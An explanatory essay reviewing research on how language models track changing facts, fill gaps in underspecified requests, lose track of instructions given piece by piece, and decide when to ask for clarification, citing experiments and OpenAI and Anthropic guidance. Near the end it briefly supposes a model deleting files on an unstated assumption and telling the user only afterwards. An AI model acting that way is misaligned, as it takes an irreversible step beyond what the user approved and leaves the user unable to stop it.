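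In the crafting game, adding the state fields raised success when the model also wrote a thought and lowered success when it didn't. This fits the experiment with locked files, where a correct record was not enough without reasoning. The shopping task doesn't fit, since the best result there came from the state alone. The shopping pages are already full of text, and Rozanov and Rei suspect that long thoughts confused the models.

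### The same facts in a different format

Even well-chosen facts can lower a model's success if they are in the wrong format. Rozanov and Rei rewrote the fields as JSON, a data format that puts every name and entry in quotation marks inside braces, without changing their content. GPT-3.5's success rate in the household fell from 77.0% to 58.5%, lower than with no state fields at all.

ReAct lost less than one point with JSON, so asking GPT-3.5 for JSON can't explain the damage by itself. Combining JSON with a longer record may be the cause. The published template also isn't quite valid JSON, because it marks an empty inventory with "None", a Python keyword.

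A code-like format can also help. Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024), in *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, had models rewrite a question and its rules as program code, with a variable for each key fact and an "if" for each condition. The models then read the code, without running it, and answered in ordinary language. GPT-3.5's score rose from 27.8 to 50.3 on the hardest of three sets of board-game questions, but fell from 63.0 to 55.0 on a set of questions about everyday rules. Code shows which conclusion depends on which condition, whereas the JSON fields only add punctuation to the same entries. A user who needs JSON for other software could let the model work in plain text and convert the result afterwards.

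The model also has to update the facts correctly. To check this, Rozanov and Rei wrote a simple program that tracked the agent's commands. For example, if the agent went to fridge 1 and the simulation accepted the command, the program changed the location to fridge 1. GPT-3.5's entries matched the program's 88% of the time. When the updates follow rules this simple, a user could have a program keep the record and insert it into the prompt, which would remove the errors in the other 12%.

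### Models that keep no running record

If a model already kept an up-to-date record internally, writing one down would be redundant. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a record in the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and tested parts of their account on a small Gemma model. Each prompt described seven boxes and their contents, listed a series of changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and ended with a sentence about one box for the model to complete.

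The researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors at the last word before the answer. If the model tracked everything, a classifier should be able to identify each object's box. In CodeLlama, these classifiers were right less than 30% of the time for objects the text had mentioned. Classifiers that only had to tell whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model seems to gather the facts about a box only after the prompt indicates which box matters.

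At that point, the model combines the relevant sentences all at once instead of replaying the changes in order. If it replayed them, the box's earlier contents should show up in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but Tang and colleagues found no such sequence.

This shortcut is particularly weak at handling removals. When the text removes an object from a box, the model attaches a kind of "removed" tag to the object in general, not just to the one in that box, which makes the object a less likely answer for every box. This did no harm in the original test because no two boxes ever held the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues wrote new cases in which it should matter, and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out.

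| Case | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that has no hat, then asks about the box that has one | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold a pill, the text removes one pill, then asks about the other box | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, puts it in another box, then asks about that box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag inside the network restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures with hats and pills, so the tag was probably the main cause. Users can avoid the case with two pills by giving each object its own name, as Alfworld does with labels such as "apple 1" and "apple 2".

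A model that writes out the contents of the boxes after each change can answer from its latest list instead of combining every change at the end. Tang and colleagues also found that the information linking a removal to a particular box weakens as more changes follow, and suggest that written reasoning helps by shortening the text over which that information has to last. They didn't test this directly, and all three models answered without reasoning. A newer model could keep a better internal record, though the limit on sequential computation per token would still apply.

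### Swaps and switches

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) shows how much written steps can improve the accuracy of several models. In one task, three people swap what they are holding. In another, five switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off. A third task, in which people change places in a line, is the swapping task in a different form. The models answered after up to ten changes, either directly or with written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after ten changes, based on 50 questions.

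| Model | Swaps, direct | Swaps, reasoning | Lights, direct | Lights, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38 | 36 | 45 | 53 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 42 | 38 | 41 | 78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 34 | 66 | 52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 62 | 68 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

Almost every model answered perfectly when there were no changes, so the models understood the questions. Asking GPT-4o to reason did not help, apparently because it reasoned anyway. Its answers grew longer with the number of changes even when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning.

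Asking for reasoning made no real difference to the three weaker models on swaps. This may be partly because the one worked example in their prompt gives only the conclusion that, considering all the swaps, person B now holds the banana, without listing who holds what after each swap. The worked example for the lights goes through the switches one at a time, and Mixtral improved by 37 points on that task. But the lights are also an easier task, since only the last switch that affects a room matters, while every swap can depend on the one before. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but they could be separated by rerunning it with a swap example that shows what all three people hold after each swap.

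All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and ten changes is a short sequence for a current reasoning model. Tracking facts across many separate conversations is a harder test.

### Old values in long conversations

Suppose a shopper tells an assistant to order 10 snack packs a week and later works out that two weeks' supply is 20. Several conversations later, the shopper cuts the order to 7 a week. When the shopper asks for the two-week total, the answer should be 14, but the only recorded total is 20.

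In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term "state drift" for cases where a model has the current fact in its prompt but acts on an old or incomplete version. They tested for this with 322 questions. With the whole conversation in its prompt and reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% correctly and gave the outdated answer 64.0% of the time.

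These scores are weak evidence of how common the problem is in ordinary use, because the researchers kept mostly scenarios that had already fooled a weaker model. On an existing benchmark, with all the relevant conversations in the prompt, the same DeepSeek model failed 36 of 306 questions. Fan and colleagues attribute 16 of those failures, about 5% of all questions, to state drift.

Their remedy is a prompt that makes the model list the changes before it answers. In up to 250 words, the model writes down every turn that set or changed something relevant to the question, in order and with turn numbers, and ends with the current values. It then answers by four rules:

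1. A later statement replaces an earlier one.
2. A standing rule outranks what happened on one past occasion.
3. A total or other derived value has to be worked out again from current inputs.
4. A fact stays valid until something replaces it or it expires.

For the snack packs, the list would show 10 a week, then the total of 20, then 7 a week. Under the third rule, the model should not reuse the 20, and 7 × 2 gives 14.

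Fan and colleagues compared this prompt with one that asked for a summary of the relevant information, also in up to 250 words. Both prompts included the whole conversation and the excerpts found by one of six memory or search systems. On 60 questions from the new test, listing the changes scored 22 to 32 points higher than the summary with Qwen3.5-9B and 15 to 27 points higher with DeepSeek. On 60 questions from the existing benchmark, it scored 12 to 25 points higher with Qwen, but the difference with DeepSeek ranged from −5 to +5 points. A stronger model may need only a reminder to collect the relevant facts, unless the questions contain traps.

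The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the list, because the prompt with the list was the only one that included the four rules. Those rules closely match the traps in the new test, and Fan and colleagues treat their results on that test as an upper bound.

When the model wrote its 250-word summary before seeing the question, it did worse than with no summary and gave outdated answers more often than under any other condition. A 250-word summary can't include everything that might matter, so one written in advance will often omit the fact needed to answer the question. StateAct avoids this problem because the agent knows its goal from the first turn.

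Fan and colleagues also built a memory system, StateMem, that extracts facts after every turn without knowing what the user will ask. With DeepSeek, it answered 36.3% of all 322 questions correctly, compared with 20.5% for the next-best system. Much of that came from marking old values as replaced, which raised accuracy from 17.4% to 29.8%. But on the 60 questions with Qwen, StateMem scored 28.3%, while listing the changes after seeing the question scored at least 56.7%. A permanent record is mainly worth building when the conversation is too long to fit in the prompt.

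The tests left out the strongest models and nearly always had reasoning switched off. In one comparison on 50 questions, DeepSeek answered 84% correctly without reasoning and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence that ordinary reasoning doesn't fix state drift.

### Letting the model choose

In all of these prompts, a researcher decided what the model should write down. A model can also make that decision. In Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Discover*, the model sees a few problems without their answers and a list of about 40 general ways of reasoning, then writes its own plan:

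1. It selects the ways of reasoning that seem useful, such as breaking a problem into parts.
2. It rewrites them for the task. For arithmetic, "break the problem into parts" might become "calculate each operation in order".
3. It turns them into a list of named fields, and fills in those fields for every problem of that kind.

The table shows percentage scores for this method and for asking for step-by-step reasoning. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult tasks, Thinking for Doing requires the model to infer what people know or want before choosing an action, and MATH is the set of competition problems.

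| Test | GPT-4, step by step | GPT-4, own plan | PaLM 2-L, step by step | PaLM 2-L, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 75 | 81 | 60 | 67 |
| Thinking for Doing | 52 | 85 | 40 | 69 |
| MATH | 71 | 73 | 42 | 50.5 |

On Thinking for Doing, the model's plan also beat a set of fields that experts had designed for that test. Fields chosen by experts are therefore not necessarily better than a model's, at least when the task depends on general knowledge about people.

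PaLM wrote a new plan for each of 200 problems from the MATH dataset. A person following these plans could have reached the right answer 87.5% of the time, but PaLM itself was right 50.5% of the time, and 74.7% of its failures were calculation mistakes. These figures are consistent with about 25 bad plans and 74 good plans that PaLM carried out badly. A user who supplied a perfect plan for every problem could have corrected the 25 failures caused by bad plans, but not the 74 caused by calculation mistakes.

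Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025), in *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and Mistral Large. They compared having the model write one plan for a whole task with having it write a new plan for each problem, and compared JSON plans with plain-text ones. On MATH, with a new plan for each problem, switching from JSON to plain text raised Llama's accuracy from 63.5% to 75.5% and Mistral's from 67.5% to 76.5%. Rozanov and Rei also saw a loss with JSON, on much smaller models.

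But the best result on their version of Thinking for Doing came from a single JSON plan for the whole task. Llama solved every problem with that plan, compared with 78.9% when it wrote a plain-text plan for each problem. The problems are all alike, so a model that has seen ten of them can work out what they have in common. On the more varied BIG-Bench Hard, writing a new plain-text plan for each problem worked slightly better than using one plan per task, by 0.7 points for Llama and 3.5 for Mistral.

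A model can also write its own examples. In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted models to come up with relevant problems and solve them before solving the new one. On a range of tasks, including GSM8K, MATH and programming problems, this did better than both "Let's think step by step" and worked examples written by people. The gain doesn't prove that the model found useful analogies, since writing out any solved problem might help. *Relevant or Random*, a 2024 study of self-generated examples, examines that question.

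Reasoning models now do much of this without a special prompt, as Gemini 3 Pro did with its lists of blocks to clear away. A user can usually let the model propose which facts to track in puzzles, mathematics and other tasks whose rules are public or stated in the prompt.

The user's knowledge matters when the relevant fact is specific to their situation. Suppose a camera rental shop wants a model to handle bookings. The model will probably record who has each camera and when it is due back. But if returned cameras must pass an inspection before they go out again, the user has to include that rule in the prompt. Without a field for the inspection, a returned camera will appear available whether or not anyone has checked it.

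The shop's owner can ask the model to suggest fields for the record, then look for two situations that would have the same entries but require different actions. For example, an inspected camera and an uninspected one would have the same entries until the owner adds a field for inspection status. The owner should then run a few bookings in which a camera comes back, fails its inspection and later passes, to see whether the model updates the field and acts on it.

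## What a model assumes when the user leaves something out

The owner of the camera shop might never mention inspections, because everyone who works there already knows about them. Requests to language models often leave out information like this. The model can ask for it, make an assumption and tell the user, or make an assumption without telling the user.

### A clear question with a missing fact

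"Order a mouse for the lab" is ambiguous because the user could want an animal or a computer accessory. "How much paint do I need for my bedroom?" has only one sensible reading, but nobody can answer it without knowing the size of the room. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of request underspecified, because the problem is clear but a fact needed to solve it is missing. Other researchers also use the word when a requirement is missing, such as that the paint shouldn't smell. Examples that fit two rules, like the fruits in alphabetical order, are closer to the ambiguous request for a mouse.

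A missing fact leaves no trace in a request, unlike an ambiguity, whose competing readings a careful reader can find in the wording. Asked how much paint a bedroom needs, a model might assume a room of 4 by 3 metres with walls 2.5 metres high, which gives 35 square metres of wall. If it also assumes two coats and a litre for every 10 square metres, it would answer "7 litres" without stating the room's dimensions. If the real room is 5 by 4 metres, the user needs 9 litres and finds out when the paint runs out. Huang and colleagues add that long conversations make this worse, because an assumption from an early turn affects every later one.

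Silent guesses are also right fairly often, which makes the problem easy to miss, because users can't tell from the correct answers alone which ones were lucky. When a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had only the initial information about patients and couldn't ask for more, it answered 58% to 69% of multiple-choice questions correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full information.

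Huang and colleagues built puzzles in which they knew which facts were missing. In the logic puzzles, the model had to decide whether a statement was true. The researchers asked models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, how many more facts they needed. The models answered "none" only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When they had to pick out the missing facts, no model chose exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time. The models solved the puzzles when given the missing facts, so their reasoning wasn't the obstacle.

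The 0.6% figure probably overstates how well models detect gaps in ordinary use, since asking how many facts are missing strongly hints that some are. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites a finding by Su and Cardie that models often flag ambiguity in a request when asked about it, but otherwise answer the same request directly.

### Requirements that models meet without being told

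Only the user knows a fact like the size of their bedroom, but a model can often guess a missing requirement from what most people would want. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models guess such requirements correctly. They studied prompts that developers write for applications such as a travel adviser, where one prompt has to work for thousands of conversations.

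The experiment covered three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The researchers collected and removed requirements like this:

1. They had GPT-4o extract requirements from published prompts, brainstorm ways a model could fail, and look for mistakes in the outputs of smaller models.
2. Three people marked the requirements they considered important. The researchers kept 20 per task, each of which at least one person had marked.
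3. They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements and left out the rest, so that every requirement appeared equally often.
4. They checked the outputs against all 20 requirements, using short programs or a model as the judge. The model's verdicts agreed with people's 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases where the prompt left out a requirement, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and the reasoning model o3-mini still met it in at least 98% of their outputs. The rate was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply in some situations but not others. For instance, a travel adviser should warn about the weather if someone plans a trip to China in July, but a model is unlikely to do this reliably unless the prompt mentions it.

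Developers don't seem to be good at predicting which requirements they need to state. When requirements from published prompts were left out, the models tested still met 65.2% of them. Much of what developers write is therefore redundant, at least for these models. People also easily forget the special cases that models miss.

Models also met unstated requirements less consistently. How often they met them varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as for stated requirements. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. One 2024 update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write skimmable text. A developer who had never asked for skimmable text, because the old version produced it anyway, would have had no warning of the change.

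Stating every requirement leaves less for the model to assume, but models follow individual requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some of the requirements conflicted, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's rate for "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3%.

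Yang and colleagues call stating every requirement an anti-pattern, which seems too harsh. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. Even if models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was stated, they would meet it only about 76% of the time when it was not. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used slightly different sets of models, but listing a requirement among 19 still seems better than omitting it.

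A well-chosen shorter list can do slightly better. The researchers used a program to search for the best set of requirements to state to Llama. It dropped about half of them, which shortened the prompts by 41–45% and raised the average from 79.7% to 83.5%. Another program, which kept the longer list but could reword, merge and reorder the requirements, reached 85.5%. So how a list is written matters at least as much as its length. Neither program improved the travel prompts by even one point.

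These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may cope with longer lists. Based on the experiment, Yang and colleagues advise developers to keep a full list of requirements outside the prompt, test every new model against all of them, and state the ones that the model doesn't meet by default. This advice doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A person chatting with a model can supply missing information later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well this works by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One instruction is a word problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the first message, the user asks only how long it will take until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages supply the rate, the target and the melting.

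GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It revealed at most one piece of information per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation, so a model that asked about melting could get an answer. The researchers didn't tell the models that more information would follow. They ran 600 instructions from six tasks, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, ten times each on 15 models.

Models performed 39% worse on average when they received an instruction piece by piece than when they received it all at once. (A diagram in the paper shows a 35% drop, but the results for individual models average 39%.) Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90.2% to 64.3% on arithmetic and from 97.8% to 36.3% on writing commands for other software. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one list, so rewording the instructions did not cause the drop.

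Splitting an instruction into just two pieces lowered performance in a smaller test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the drop isn't limited to tests that reveal many pieces one at a time, which may seem unfair. The scoring was also lenient, since a conversation counted as a success as soon as any attempt was right.

Laban and Hayashi split the drop into lost ability and lost reliability. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over repeated runs of the same instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, which widened the gap to about 50 points. The same model, given the same facts, could succeed in one conversation and fail in the next.

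Separating ability from reliability makes the loss of ability look smaller than many users would consider it. Four of the six tasks are scored pass or fail. Suppose a model solves a task in all ten runs when it gets the full instruction at once, but in only three of ten when it gets the instruction in pieces. Its 90th percentile score is 100 in both cases, so the whole decline counts as unreliability. The result shows that models seldom become unable to do the task, but a user who has only one conversation still gets the right answer much less often.

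Most of the trouble started when models answered too early. In the snowball problem, a model given the rate and the target but not the melting can calculate 60 / 20 = 3 hours. Melting removes 8 of the 20 snowballs made each hour, leaving 12, so the right answer is 60 / 12 = 5 hours. Laban and Hayashi found that models filled gaps with assumptions, proposed complete solutions, and then relied too heavily on them when new facts arrived. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others. Their replies were longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

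Repeating the facts helps, but it doesn't undo the damage. The table shows GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks.

| How GPT-4o received the information | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete instruction at the start | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one list at the start | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message with all the pieces | 76.6 |

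Models score 14 points lower when a conversation ends with a full summary than when they get the same facts in a list at the start. The difference must come from what precedes the summary, including the model's own wrong attempts. Camassa and Shiller's experiments showed that earlier replies can also make a model less likely to follow an explicit instruction. A user who has worked out what they want over several turns would probably get better results by starting a new conversation and putting everything in one message.

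Training can remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to hold off answering in the early turns, then give the answer it would have given to the complete instruction. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on instructions that arrived in pieces from 44.7% to 71.7%. The newest models that Laban and Hayashi tested were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their 39% is not a reliable estimate for the models of late 2026.

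### Which omissions cost most

Sometimes the user has no later turn in which to add what they left out. A deep research agent, for example, takes one question, searches the web over many steps and returns a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that question is missing details.

In a study of what people leave out of their questions, three junior researchers used a report-writing agent for their own work and rewrote any question that produced an unsatisfactory report. In 176 cases, the final question contained information that the first one had lacked. The first question lacked a limit on scope, such as a period, place or population, in 45% of these cases. It lacked a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer, such as a comparison or a format, in 33%.

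Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from the questions in three existing benchmarks. They ran GPT-5.4 with search tools and two smaller models trained for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch. Another model scored each report by how well it answered the original, complete question. The table shows the average scores of the three agents, in percent.

| Benchmark | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | Vague terms | All three changes |
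|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 74.7 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | 48.0 | 47.1 | 42.6 | 44.3 | 29.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 42.6 | 41.7 | 38.5 | 34.4 | 24.4 |

Vague terms lowered scores most on two benchmarks, and missing scope lowered them most on the third. Missing preferences usually lowered them least. The columns don't cover quite the same questions, because the researchers could remove a detail only where there was one, and just 27 of the 500 ResearchQA questions stated a preference. On matching questions, removing scope and replacing terms each lowered scores significantly in seven of nine comparisons, and removing preferences did so in four.

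Even removing all three kinds of information did not significantly change the share of citations that supported their claims. One question asked about a nebulized drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's report shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 83% to 42%. Checking the citations would not have revealed the problem, because they supported the claims in a report on a different question.

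Even good judgement can't always supply the missing detail. In another question, the researchers replaced the species name *Duddingtonia flagrans* with "a fungus". No agent could have worked out which fungus the user meant, so the best it could have done was ask.

Leaving out details can also make a model's answers to everyday questions less accurate. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean online forums, such as "How do I remove this?" next to a photo of a ceiling fitting. They rewrote each question to spell out what the user had left to the picture. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. Letting GPT-5 search the web raised its score on the original questions by 7.6 points, compared with 9.6 points for the rewriting.

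Only part of the gain comes from making the user's wishes clear, because the rewritten questions also describe what is in the picture, and some name the video game or program it shows. These details do part of the task for a small model with poor vision. The experiment is therefore better evidence that context helps than that models misread what people want.

### What developers want models to do

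Both OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to fill gaps sensibly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to choose from, and someone who wants their essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content. Claude should also respect standards that the user would never think to mention, such as keeping a program in its existing language.

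Askell and colleagues also warn Claude against making too many assumptions about what the user "really" wants, and tell it to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". Taken strictly, the second instruction would cover the mouse but not the paint, though Anthropic probably didn't mean to draw this distinction.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) says that when the user's intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, "stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate". It should avoid trivial questions and assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want.

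The standard is stricter when the model can take actions. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails and cancel unread newsletters, the model should offer to archive the emails instead and show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. When a user asks for a business trip to London to be booked, the approved reply lists the model's assumptions, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks once whether they are right. This is a good compromise because one question covers half a dozen guesses and the user only has to correct the wrong ones.

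OpenAI's newest advice to developers puts more weight on continuing with the task. When the user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation, which is inconvenient in a long task that nobody is watching. OpenAI therefore suggests a prompt that tells the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. The model should stop only if the scope changes significantly, it is stuck, a decision belongs to the user, or the next action is destructive or can't be undone.

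Developers need to specify the outcome they want and which decisions need the user's input. For programming, they should also describe the project's conventions and any behaviour that other code relies on. Models in the study by Yang and colleagues seldom met conditional, local requirements like these without being told to. Developers can also give GPT-6.2 a tool for sending the user a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

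Stated aims are weak evidence of what models do. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its models did not yet fully match it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests to measure how closely the models follow it.

### Asking, assuming openly and assuming silently

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the model's guess is to be wrong and how much a wrong guess would cost. A simple rule is to ask if

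p × L > c

where p is the probability that the guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the bedroom differs enough from the assumed one to matter, and that a wrong answer means another half-hour trip to the paint shop. The expected loss is 12 minutes, so a question that takes ten seconds to answer is clearly worthwhile. If there is a 5% chance that the user wants the answer in gallons, and converting it takes a minute, the expected loss is three seconds. The model should just answer in litres.

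By default, models seem to ask for clarification too rarely. When Wen and colleagues removed all three kinds of information, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of cases, and the other two agents asked in 2% or fewer. All three usually gave no sign that anything was missing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier studies with similar results. In one, agents tended to invent missing values for the tools they were using, and in another, models became less likely to ask as the conversation went on.

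Telling a model to ask more often isn't enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead used reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first is for asking when the request is ambiguous and answering when it isn't. The second measures how much more probable the correct answer becomes after the user replies, so a vague question gets little reward.

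Asking too many questions can also defeat the purpose of asking. OpenAI worries that users who must confirm every trivial action will get into the habit of approving everything, including the actions that matter.

A stated assumption takes the user only a moment to read. "For a room of 4 by 3 metres, about 7 litres" is as useful as the bare number if the assumed size is right, and easy to correct if it's wrong. Yet Wen and colleagues found no benefit. In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more points than reports in which the agent hadn't detected the missing information.

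This result is not a reason to avoid stating assumptions. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents were probably more likely to state an assumption when the gap was large, and that large gaps would lower the score anyway. More importantly, a stated assumption is valuable because the user can correct it, and the experiment scored the first report without giving anyone the chance. A fairer test would let a user read the assumptions and send one correction, then score the second report.

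When a model acts on an assumption, it may tell the user too late. If it deletes files and then says it assumed the user no longer needed them, the files are already gone. Even in a written report, an assumption stated on page nine is hardly better than an unstated one, so the model should state it before the work that depends on it.

Models should make most assumptions about small details silently. A reply that listed its language, length, tone and units of measurement would be tiresome, and models usually get these right. Relying on a silent assumption for something important is risky because it can change without the user being told. The GPT-4o update that made text harder to skim is a mild example. If an update removed a reminder about visas, a traveller might not learn that they needed a visa until they reached the airport.

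A user can settle much of this by specifying in the prompt which decisions the model can make without comment, which assumptions it should state, and when it should ask. In the camera shop, the model could choose the wording of a confirmation message without comment. It could assume that a customer who books "the weekend" will return the camera on Monday morning, as long as it includes that return time in the confirmation. But if the record doesn't show whether a camera has passed its inspection, the model should ask before promising it to anyone.
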